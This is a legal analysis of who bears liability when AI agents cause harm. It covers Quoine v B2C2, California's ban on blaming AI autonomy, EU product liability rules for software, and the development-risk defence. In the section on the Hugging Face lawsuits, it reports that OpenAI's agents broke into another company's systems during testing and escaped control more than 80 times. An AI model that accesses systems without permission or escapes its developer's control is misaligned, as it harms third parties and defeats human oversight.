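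Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". This is narrower than the rule people often cite the case for, that businesses are liable for whatever their AI tells customers. An airline with a thorough record of testing might have had a stronger defence. The award was only $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The case still helps supporters of deployer liability because the tribunal readily attributed the chatbot's words to the airline.

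A larger dispute in Singapore involved trades that software made without anyone approving them. B2C2, a trading firm, used an algorithm on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's own systems caused the algorithm to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate of around 0.04, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades when it found out, and B2C2 sued.

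Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and the majority chose the programmer's. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had no such knowledge, and Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

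The algorithm's trades were therefore B2C2's trades, although no human had agreed to the price. That supports attributing an agent's acts to its deployer, at least in contract. But when the law also required knowledge, the court looked for it in a person. It could do so because the algorithm was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. A person who sets up an agent built on a language model may have no idea what it will offer next month. If courts applied *Quoine* to such an agent, its deployer might be bound by the agent's bargains but fall outside any rule that required the deployer to know what the agent was about to do.

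### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers a landlord who only uses agents as well as their developer.

Under the ban, as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise any other affirmative defence, and present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", meaning someone else's share of the blame.

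The state Senate added those exceptions in September 2025. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the earlier version of the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to foreseeability or to another company's fault. TechNet also feared that the bill would create no-fault liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and only removed "a theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California.

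If the ventilation case arose in California, the landlord couldn't tell the jury that it wasn't responsible because the agents had made their own decision. It could still argue that no careful person would have expected a noise complaint to lead to a ventilation shutdown, and that the developer had concealed a known problem. But it would be difficult to assign part of the blame to the agents, because they are not persons or legal entities.

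The forbidden argument is hard to separate from the permitted one. A defendant who says "The agents acted on their own, and nobody could have foreseen it" is making both. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis of the final bill, lists foreseeability among the matters a defendant can still raise, but also describes the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably" as one the bill seeks to foreclose. A tenant's lawyer would quote the second passage, but the landlord has the stronger argument because the statute expressly preserves evidence of foreseeability.

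In an example from the same analysis, a company skips recommended safety checks on navigation software for self-driving cars, and the software misreads a road closure and accelerates into a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving flaws in the design or testing, and the company can't avoid liability by blaming the AI's "decision". The example does not cover a company that tested properly, but the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that claimants must still prove every element of their claims.

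### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing some of its models, AI agents running on them broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company's network. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards. Both officials were alleging fault, because they criticised how OpenAI ran its test.

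The first lawsuit, which the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court, goes further towards attributing the agents' conduct to OpenAI. LASST argued in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private claims over unlawful business practices. It relies on section 1714.46 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents did it, and describes the company as both the agents' developer and their deployer.

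Even if the court accepts all this, LASST must still establish knowledge. The computer crime law prohibits *knowingly* accessing a system without permission, and attributing the agents' acts to OpenAI does not automatically mean that OpenAI had the required knowledge. *Quoine* raised much the same difficulty. LASST pleads that the agents acted knowingly, but also that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which would supply a human state of mind.

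The other obstacle is that the systems the agents entered weren't LASST's. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that for this LASST relies on dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could dispute whether those hours are harm that its AI caused. LASST seeks an injunction and legal fees but no damages. Constantin's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

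California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in the same court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety. According to *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

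Bonta's case depends heavily on what the company knew and did. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a deployer were liable for its agents' actions regardless of what it foresaw, he would not need to prove that. But knowledge matters in Californian nuisance law. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

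OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company also told the Associated Press it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may hurt the company in court. A danger that every major laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable, and American courts have been free to find a whole industry careless since *The T.J. Hooper*.

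No step after the filing of the complaint has been reported in either case. Neither is likely to settle the landlord's position. OpenAI both built and ran the models, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer. The agents also escaped during a test, before anyone could have relied on a finished assessment.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want new legislation that would hold the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when those models are misused. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A rule limited to misuse might not help the tenant, whose landlord was using the agents for their intended purpose.

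## The view that makers should pay without fault

In the ventilation example, companies other than the landlord wrote the software that stopped the fans. Supporters of no-fault liability for makers would let the injured tenant claim compensation from those companies, even if they had been careful.

Justice Roger Traynor gave the classic argument for making manufacturers pay without fault in *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), after a bottle exploded in the hand of a waitress, Gladys Escola. The California Supreme Court found for her because a jury could infer that the bottler had been careless. Traynor agreed with the result but thought the bottler should be liable whether or not it had been careless. He argued that an accident can ruin the person who suffers it, whereas a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product.

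Suppose a developer sells its ventilation agent to 20,000 landlords, and defects in the agent injure five people a year at a cost of €200,000 each. Compensating all of them costs €1 million a year, which the developer can cover by charging each landlord €50 more a year, whereas an injured tenant could hardly pay €200,000 alone.

Supporters add that the developer chose the risk. It could have sold a controller that follows fixed rules, but an agent that works things out for itself is worth more to customers. Making the developer pay also gives it a reason to look for safeguards that don't exist yet. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the developer left out a precaution that was reasonable at the time, so a developer that invents a better one may only raise the standard it has to meet. Under no-fault liability, research that prevented two of the five injuries would save the developer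 €400,000 a year.

The EU's legislators accepted much of this reasoning. In the opening paragraphs of the revised Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), they call no-fault liability "the sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. The 1985 Directive used almost the same words, and neither law offers any evidence that other means would fail. The legislators' point about information is more convincing. Manufacturers know far more than victims about how their products work, and a victim might otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to a court.

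In 2010 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued against product liability for widely sold goods. They thought customers' choices and safety regulation already push makers towards safety, while legal and administrative costs consume about as much money as the victims receive. Their point about customers' choices is weaker for the tenant, who didn't choose the agent and may not know which one the landlord bought.

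A more serious difficulty is that insurance works best when accidents are independent. If one bad update stopped the fans in all 20,000 buildings on the same night and injured someone in 1% of them, the developer would owe €40 million, or 40 times its usual yearly bill. Germany's 1989 Product Liability Act capped a maker's total liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. The revised Directive does not allow such caps. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected to losing the cap and to the inclusion of software.

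### How far software counts as a product

Software is a product under Article 4 of the revised Directive, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A hosted agent sold by subscription is therefore a product, and so is an agent that a company gives away in the course of business. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into an agent it sells is liable for the software's defects.

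Small firms get little relief. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a history of the law, Parliament wanted to exempt small software makers where another business would be liable for the damage. The final text only allows a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software to agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm, and the victim can still sue the small firm.

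But information is not a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest court on EU law, had already made a similar distinction in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

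A developer might compare a chatbot's wrong answer to the horseradish column. That comparison helps the developer much less when an agent stops the fans itself, because the legislators included software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". The developer would have a stronger argument if the agent had only recommended switching off the fans and the landlord had done it.

### The safety that people may expect

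Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider what the public at large may expect, so the standard does not depend on how nervous or relaxed a particular tenant is. Parliament had proposed the expectations of an "average person", but the member states' governments preferred the public at large.

The developer cannot lower the standard much with a warning. The legislators wrote that a maker cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". A warning in the manual that the agent may behave unpredictably would be part of the evidence, but would not make a dangerous agent safe. The landlord's 500 recorded scenarios do not set the standard either, because the standard depends on what the public expects of the product, and the scenarios show only what one customer checked.

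The court must take all the circumstances into account, and some of those in Article 7 are especially important for agents. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. For example, a developer can expect a busy landlord to connect the agent without reading all the instructions. Another is the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

The court must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one, including products connected to it. The tenant's lawyer would probably rely heavily on this. Anyone who sells an agent to control ventilation can expect other software to send it requests, and some will be about noise. The developer would reply that nobody could have expected this particular exchange between three agents.

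Foreseeability therefore matters here as well as in negligence, but in a different way. The tenant may succeed by showing that people would foreseeably connect the agent to other software, and that the public could expect the agent to keep the air flowing when they did. The tenant does not have to show that a reasonable developer would have anticipated the accident.

### Recital 32 and unexpected behaviour

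The recitals that open an EU law are numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons. In recital 32 of the revised Directive, they wrote that people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. They concluded that a maker that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay when the product's behaviour hurts someone. The quoted phrase comes close to describing emergent behaviour.

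However, the Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a recital can be used to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it added that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot be used to justify departing from the law's provisions.

On a narrow reading of recital 32, a developer can't defend itself by saying that it didn't expect the agent's behaviour. This fits Article 7, which already requires the court to consider a product's ability to learn, and the recital makes clear that the legislators meant that ability to count against the maker. A broader reading, under which a developer would be liable whenever its agent did something unexpected and hurt somebody, would probably fail because Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect. Unpredictable behaviour may help a deployer defend a negligence claim, because it makes the accident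 harder to foresee, but under the revised Directive it is a reason why the maker's product may be defective.

Many agents run on a model that stays the same after release, although they may keep notes or gain access to new tools. Under the narrower reading, their developers could also argue that such an agent has not "developed" anything and has merely met a new situation. But the factors in Article 7 are only examples, so a court could consider the agent's unpredictability even if it had learned nothing since the sale.

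National legislators might not repeat the recital. The German federal government's bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), includes the ability to learn among the factors in its section on defects, but that section contains nothing about makers remaining liable for unexpected behaviour. A German court would still have to interpret the rule in the light of the Directive, including its recitals.

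### One accident in millions of nights

Suppose the ventilation agent has run safely in almost every building but failed badly in one. English judges have dealt with comparable problems under the legislation that implemented the 1985 Directive, and have reached different conclusions.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Most donated blood was free of the virus, but the judge held that the infected bags were defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood in every bag. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a patient's artificial hip broke three years after the operation. The judge held that it was not defective, because no medical product is completely safe and the stem's failure did not prove that its design offered too little safety.

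The infected bags differed from the others, but the hip was made exactly as the manufacturer intended. An agent is usually like the hip, because the copy that stopped the tenant's fans is the same program as the copies that kept the air flowing elsewhere. A court would therefore probably examine the design and ask how much failure the public has to accept.

The agent works 7.3 million nights a year across 20,000 buildings. If it dangerously shuts off the air once in every million nights, it will do so about seven times a year. Human caretakers would do so 73 times a year if they made the same mistake once in every 100,000 nights. A developer with figures like these could argue that its agent is far safer than the caretakers it replaced, and that the public can't expect perfection.

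The tenant could reply that a good average doesn't excuse leaving out an obvious safeguard. The fixed control that keeps the fans on while the boiler is running costs €500 a year. If it would have prevented all seven shutdowns, the public could reasonably expect an agent with power over the ventilation to have it, whatever caretakers used to do.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar question in 2009. A driver blamed his stroke on his side airbags, which had gone off after he steered onto an unpaved verge. The court held that if a maker can't design out a danger like this, a judge must weigh the kind of risk and its probability against the product's benefits to decide whether the maker should have sold the product at all.

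No-fault liability for a faulty design looks a lot like negligence. Critics say that courts end up asking whether the maker made a reasonable choice, and they are partly right. But the court is judging the agent rather than the people who built it. A developer whose engineers worked hard and followed every industry guideline can still lose if their agent was less safe than the public could expect.

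A single accident may also be enough if it involves an obvious malfunction, since the court then presumes a defect unless the maker disproves it. The legislators give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The overnight shutdown is harder to classify, because the fans stopped on the agent's command and the tenants had complained about the noise.

If one tenant proves that the agent's design is defective, the next claimant could have a much easier task. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to treat a device as defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, even if nobody had found a fault in that particular device. The legislators adopted the idea in recital 30, which refers to products from the same production series. Identical copies of a program seem an even clearer case than pacemakers,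 although the recital's wording suits manufactured goods better than software.

### Makers who keep control after the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This makes sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer can't alter after selling it, but the developer of a hosted agent may alter the agent every week.

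The revised Directive keeps this defence but restricts it for products that remain within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a maker has control if it can supply software updates, either itself or through another company. It also has control if it connects a component or modifies the product, or consents to someone else doing so. Article 11(2) then prevents the maker from relying on the late appearance of a defect due to any of four causes within its control:

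- a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough in law to make it a new product.

Suppose the landlord buys the ventilation agent in January 2027. In May the developer replaces the underlying model over the internet, and in October the new version stops the fans. The developer can't avoid liability by proving that the version it sold in January was safe. If the landlord had instead bought a copy that runs on a computer in the basement and that the developer can't update, the developer could still argue that the defect arose after the sale.

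Withholding updates doesn't help a developer that can supply them, because its control depends on that ability and a missing safety update is one of the four causes. The revised Directive thus avoids much of the perverse incentive that A&O Shearman sees in negligence law, where releasing updates may make a duty of care more likely. Releasing an improved version also doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. A developer could still give up the ability to update its agent, which would restore the defence but might make the product more dangerous.

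Control also affects the date used to judge the product's safety. A court normally considers the safety that people could expect when the maker released the product, but if the maker keeps control after release, the relevant date is when that control ends. The developer of a hosted agent may never give up control, in which case the most natural date is the day of the accident, although the Directive does not state this explicitly. If newspapers reported in June that similar agents had switched off ventilation systems, the public could expect greater safety from this agent in October than in January.

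The position is less clear when agents come from different developers. Under Recital 18, a maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. The ventilation agent's developer could therefore argue that it had no control over the messaging agent, and that the danger arose only when the landlord attached it. The tenant's best answer, which does not rely on Article 11(2), is that the ventilation agent was already defective when it went on sale because it would cut off the air at another program's request.

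### What the tenant and the shop can recover

The revised Directive clearly covers the tenant's injury. If the tenant proves the defect and the causal link, the developer must pay for medical treatment and lost earnings, and for pain and suffering as far as national law allows. Article 6 also covers medically recognised psychological harm. The developer can't exclude any of this liability in its contract with the landlord.

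The developer also can't reduce the tenant's compensation by blaming the landlord. If a defective agent and a badly maintained boiler together caused the poisoning, the developer still owes the tenant the full amount, though it may be able to recover a share from the landlord under national law. The landlord's record of its tests could be important in a dispute between the two, but a gap in that record doesn't reduce the tenant's compensation.

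The shop can't recover its €40,000 of lost trade. A company that owns the shop has no claim, because only natural persons (human beings) can be victims under the Directive. A company such as a health insurer may, however, take over a human victim's claim after paying the bills. A shopkeeper who trades without a company is a natural person, but lost trade on its own is pure economic loss, which the Directive doesn't cover. For the same reason, an unhurt neighbour who had to spend the night in a hotel couldn't claim the cost of the room.

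The result would change if the gas had also put the shopkeeper in hospital. The Directive covers all material losses resulting from an injury, so the shopkeeper could claim the income lost while recovering. It does not cover damage to stock that the shopkeeper used only for business. A van used for deliveries during the week and family trips at the weekend would be covered, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. The rule for data is stricter, so if an agent wiped a laptop containing the shop's accounts and the family's photographs, the shopkeeper could claim for the photographs but not the accounts.

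These limits leave out much of the harm that business agents are likely to cause. An agent that orders too much stock or sends money to the wrong supplier usually injures nobody. The affected businesses must rely on contract or negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

A victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

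### Products released from 9 December 2026

Whether the revised Directive applies depends on the date of the product's release, not the date of the accident. The 1985 rules normally still apply to an agent released in November 2026 that injures someone in 2028. Lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product under those rules.

This rule is hard to apply to hosted agents. A manufacturer places each kettle on the market separately, but thousands of customers may use one hosted agent that first went on sale in 2025. If a landlord subscribes in 2027, the landlord might argue that the developer supplied a new product, and the developer might argue that the product was already on the market. The dispute ends if the developer has substantially modified the agent after 8 December 2026, because the law treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A substantial modification can come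 from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning, but smaller updates don't make the product new.

The Directive required member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany did so before the deadline. The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. It is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. The government's bill followed the Directive closely on software, control and later defects. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the courts will have to work out when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

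Austria was late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, and the consultation ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill, according to Januschewsky. The draft would cover products released after 8 December. Januschewsky, who was about to release an email app, advises other small software makers to act as if the new law already applied.

A victim in Vienna might not be able to rely on the Directive in the meantime. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), a woman wanted to cancel an English course under a consumer directive that Italy had failed to implement. The Court of Justice held that she could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law to match an overdue directive as far as they can, but Austria's 1988 Act defines a product as a tangible movable thing, or energy, and a court would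 find it hard to stretch those words to cover a hosted agent. A state that causes loss by its delay may have to compensate the victim.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

When the Commission proposed the revised Directive in September 2022, it also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the AI did. This would have made it easier to connect carelessness to an injury, but claimants would still have had to prove the carelessness.

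The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed with each other. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. When a phone charger explodes, she said, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the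 EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had taken a similar position in Dublin the week before. Jahangir told Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, that Virkkunen had repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Uuk replied that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law. One of them was Axel Voss, who belongs to the same group as Kokalari, so the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly.

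The comparison with a phone charger is a weak argument for a new law, because the revised Directive already treats the developer of a defective agent that poisons a tenant much like the charger's maker. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because fining the developer under the AI Act does not cover the tenant's hospital bills.

Van Sparrentak has a better argument about testing. Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the main victim was a company, which could not have claimed under the revised Directive anyway. The withdrawn proposal might have helped such a victim to prove fault, but reviving it would not give companies the no-fault protection that the comparison with a charger suggests. The EU would need a new law for that, covering harm to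 businesses and harm from unreleased products.

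## The view that undiscoverable defects should be excused

Supporters of the development-risk defence mostly accept that makers should pay for defective products even when they were careful, but they want an exception for defects that nobody could have found at the time. They argue that if the best available science could not have shown that the ventilation agent would cut off the air, the developer could not have prevented the accident, estimated its cost or insured against it.

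No-fault liability is supposed to make firms look for safeguards, but a firm can't design a safeguard against a danger it can't detect. It can only do more research in general or release fewer new products.

It can't set a sensible price either. The developer that added €50 a year to each landlord's bill could set that surcharge because it knew its agent injured about five people a year. If the number could be anywhere from 0 to 500, the right surcharge could be anywhere from €0 to €5,000.

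Insurers have the same problem. Before covering a risk, they want to know how likely the event is, how large the loss could be and how often such events happen. In the early 2000s, Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues studied the defence for the European Commission, on behalf of the Fondazione Rosselli, a research institute in Turin. Insurers told the researchers that they could not evaluate development risks (*Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*).

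The study also warned that liability for unforeseeable harm could lead a cautious firm to give up a fairly safe product while a reckless firm carried on. Victims might still go unpaid. Mad cow disease, for example, had caused about 150 deaths and cost the livestock industry an estimated €90 billion, far more than the makers of cattle feed could have paid.

Consumer groups reply that the injured person couldn't have detected the defect either. The tenant is even less able than the developer to price the risk or insure against it, and gets none of the profit from selling the agent.

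### From thalidomide to Article 7(e)

Izquierdo Grau traces the argument over undiscoverable defects back to the thalidomide disaster in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations.

In 1976 Germany made drug companies liable even for dangers that nobody could have detected, and a draft European directive applied the same rule to products in general. Three years later the European Parliament proposed to exempt a maker that could prove the defect had been undetectable. The member states could not agree, and the 1985 Directive was a compromise. Article 7(e) excused a maker if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the maker put the product into circulation.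 Article 15 let each country remove that excuse.

### The most advanced accessible knowledge

The United Kingdom put the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in different words. A maker could escape liability if, given the state of knowledge, a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the UK to court because it thought this wording turned no-fault liability back into negligence, by letting a maker point to the usual precautions in its industry.

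In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission because it had not shown that British courts would apply the Act in that way. But the judgment set a demanding test. To escape liability, the maker has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced science and technology of the time. What the maker knew and what other firms in its industry usually did are irrelevant. The relevant knowledge is also not limited to one industry, so the developer of a ventilation agent must take account of research on gas safety and on how software agents interact, even if no ventilation company has ever read it.

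But the knowledge must have been accessible. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, compared an American study in an international English-language journal with one published by an academic in Manchuria, in Chinese, in a local journal. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European maker to know about the Manchurian study. Izquierdo Grau points out that translation software and AI have since made such ignorance harder to claim.

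For AI agents, the accessibility requirement probably matters more for research that companies keep secret. Alaimo and colleagues explain that English courts have treated a company's unpublished laboratory work as inaccessible to others. If a rival has privately found that noise complaints can lead agents to stop the fans, the developer can still say that this knowledge was out of reach. The developer would struggle to prove that nobody could discover this if its own engineers already had, even though the test does not depend on what the maker actually knew.

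### An untested defect can still be discoverable

A developer can't rely on the defence merely because its assessment didn't cover the behaviour that caused the harm, as the English case *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000) shows. A twelve-year-old boy was helping to fasten a sleeping bag to his brother's pushchair when an elastic strap sprang back and its buckle hit him in the eye. The accident happened in 1990, two years before the first similar accident recorded on a public database.

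According to the law firm CMS, the Court of Appeal found that Mothercare had not been negligent but that the product was defective. The court also refused the development-risk defence, because anyone could have found the problem by stretching the strap and letting go, which required no advance in science. A company can therefore have taken reasonable care and still be unable to show that a defect was undiscoverable.

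The same reasoning would count against a developer that had tested its ventilation agent only in isolation. Running it alongside a messaging agent and a scheduling agent needs no new science either, and IMDA's framework already recommends testing agents together.

It is harder to say whether a very rare failure was undiscoverable. Suppose the agents dangerously shut off the air once in a million nights. A developer that simulated 10,000 nights would have only a 1% chance of seeing this happen, and would need to simulate about 3 million nights for a 95% chance.

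Legal scholars disagree about how far cost matters. Some count only knowledge that a maker could obtain at feasible cost. Hans Claudius Taschner, writing in 1986, would refuse the defence whenever the technical tools for discovering the defect existed. On his view the developer would lose, because it could have bought more computing time.

Alaimo and colleagues think this is too strict, and use thalidomide as their example. Researchers began testing it on pregnant animals only after the harm became known, and then needed time to find a species in which the drug caused malformations. The tools for those tests already existed, but nobody would have thought to try that species. A developer could similarly argue that 3 million simulated nights would have revealed nothing unless someone had thought to include tenants who complained about noise. That argument might work for a very unusual combination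 of events, but it is weak here because tenants can be expected to complain about noisy fans.

### The Dutch blood supplier that won

The defence succeeded in Amsterdam in 1999 against a patient who had contracted HIV from a blood transfusion and sued the supplier, the Sanquin Foundation. Sanquin had carried out the two required tests, and neither had indicated infection. The district court held that Sanquin did not have to carry out a third test, which might have given more protection but was experimental and laborious and needed equipment that was not yet available. The court added that the small chance of catching HIV from a transfusion was not general knowledge. English judges have since disagreed with Dutch ones about whether a known general danger defeats the defence.

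To be in a position similar to Sanquin's, the developer of an agent would have to show that it had used the available tests and that finding the defect would have required a method that was still experimental. A developer that skipped an established test because it took too long could not show this.

Few makers besides Sanquin have succeeded with the defence. In *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, their workshop slides for the Rosselli study, Calderini and Cantamessa noted that the defence seemed to have little practical value to producers because it was interpreted so narrowly.

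### American courts and unknowable dangers

American courts have argued about the same problem, mostly in cases about missing warnings. In *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers said nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow that defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, and that making them pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also wanted to spare juries a long and confusing dispute about what scientists could have known decades earlier.

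Two years later, the same court retreated in *Feldman v Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a woman whose teeth had turned grey because she had taken an antibiotic as a small child. The court held that a drug company's duty to warn depended on what it could reasonably have known at the time, but that the company had to prove the information had not been available. The court also limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case.

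Massachusetts made a similar change in *Vassallo v Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Its highest court had previously assumed that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product, even those that science could not yet identify. The court now held that a manufacturer need not warn of a risk that was not reasonably foreseeable and that reasonable testing could not have revealed. Baxter still lost because the jury had also found it negligent.

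Most American states now take roughly the position in *Vassallo*, but a few still hold manufacturers liable for unknowable dangers. Hawaii's Supreme Court did so in an asbestos case in 1987.

The usual American rule excuses makers more readily than the European one. Suppose reasonable testing would have missed the overnight shutdown, but a specialist using the most advanced published method would have found it. A court following *Vassallo* could excuse a developer that gave no warning. A European court would have to reject the development-risk defence, because the developer could not prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

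### Why software makers can still use the defence

The European Parliament and Council kept the defence in Article 11(1)(e) of the revised Directive. Makers that keep control of their software can still use it, because Article 11(2) limits only the separate defence in Article 11(1)(c), for defects that appear after release. The developer of a hosted agent can therefore try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

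Writing about the Commission's proposal, Izquierdo Grau argued that the defence should be removed for AI or interpreted very restrictively, because unpredictability is an inherent risk of AI that makers should bear. The legislators did not exclude AI from the defence in the final text. A claimant could quote recital 32 on unexpected behaviour, but a recital can't override a defence that an article grants.

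The defence is for makers, importers and the other businesses that Article 8 makes liable. A landlord that merely uses an agent is not normally liable under the Directive, so it does not need the defence. If the tenant sues it for negligence, it must rely instead on the rule against hindsight from *Roe v Minister of Health*.

### Which date counts for an agent updated every week

Under the 1985 Directive, a maker could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went into circulation, even if it was discovered later. The revised Directive adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". For a hosted agent, that period may last until the accident.

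Suppose the developer releases the agent in January 2027 with a defect that nobody can yet discover. In June, researchers publish a new testing method that would reveal the defect. In October, the fans stop and the tenant is poisoned.

The developer would say that "or" gives it a choice, so proving that the defect was undiscoverable in January is enough. This is a natural meaning of "or", and the legislators repeated the word in Article 18 and recital 59. They could also have written a clearer rule, as they did in Article 7, which expressly moves the date for judging a product's safety "where the manufacturer retains control". Article 11(1)(e) contains no such phrase.

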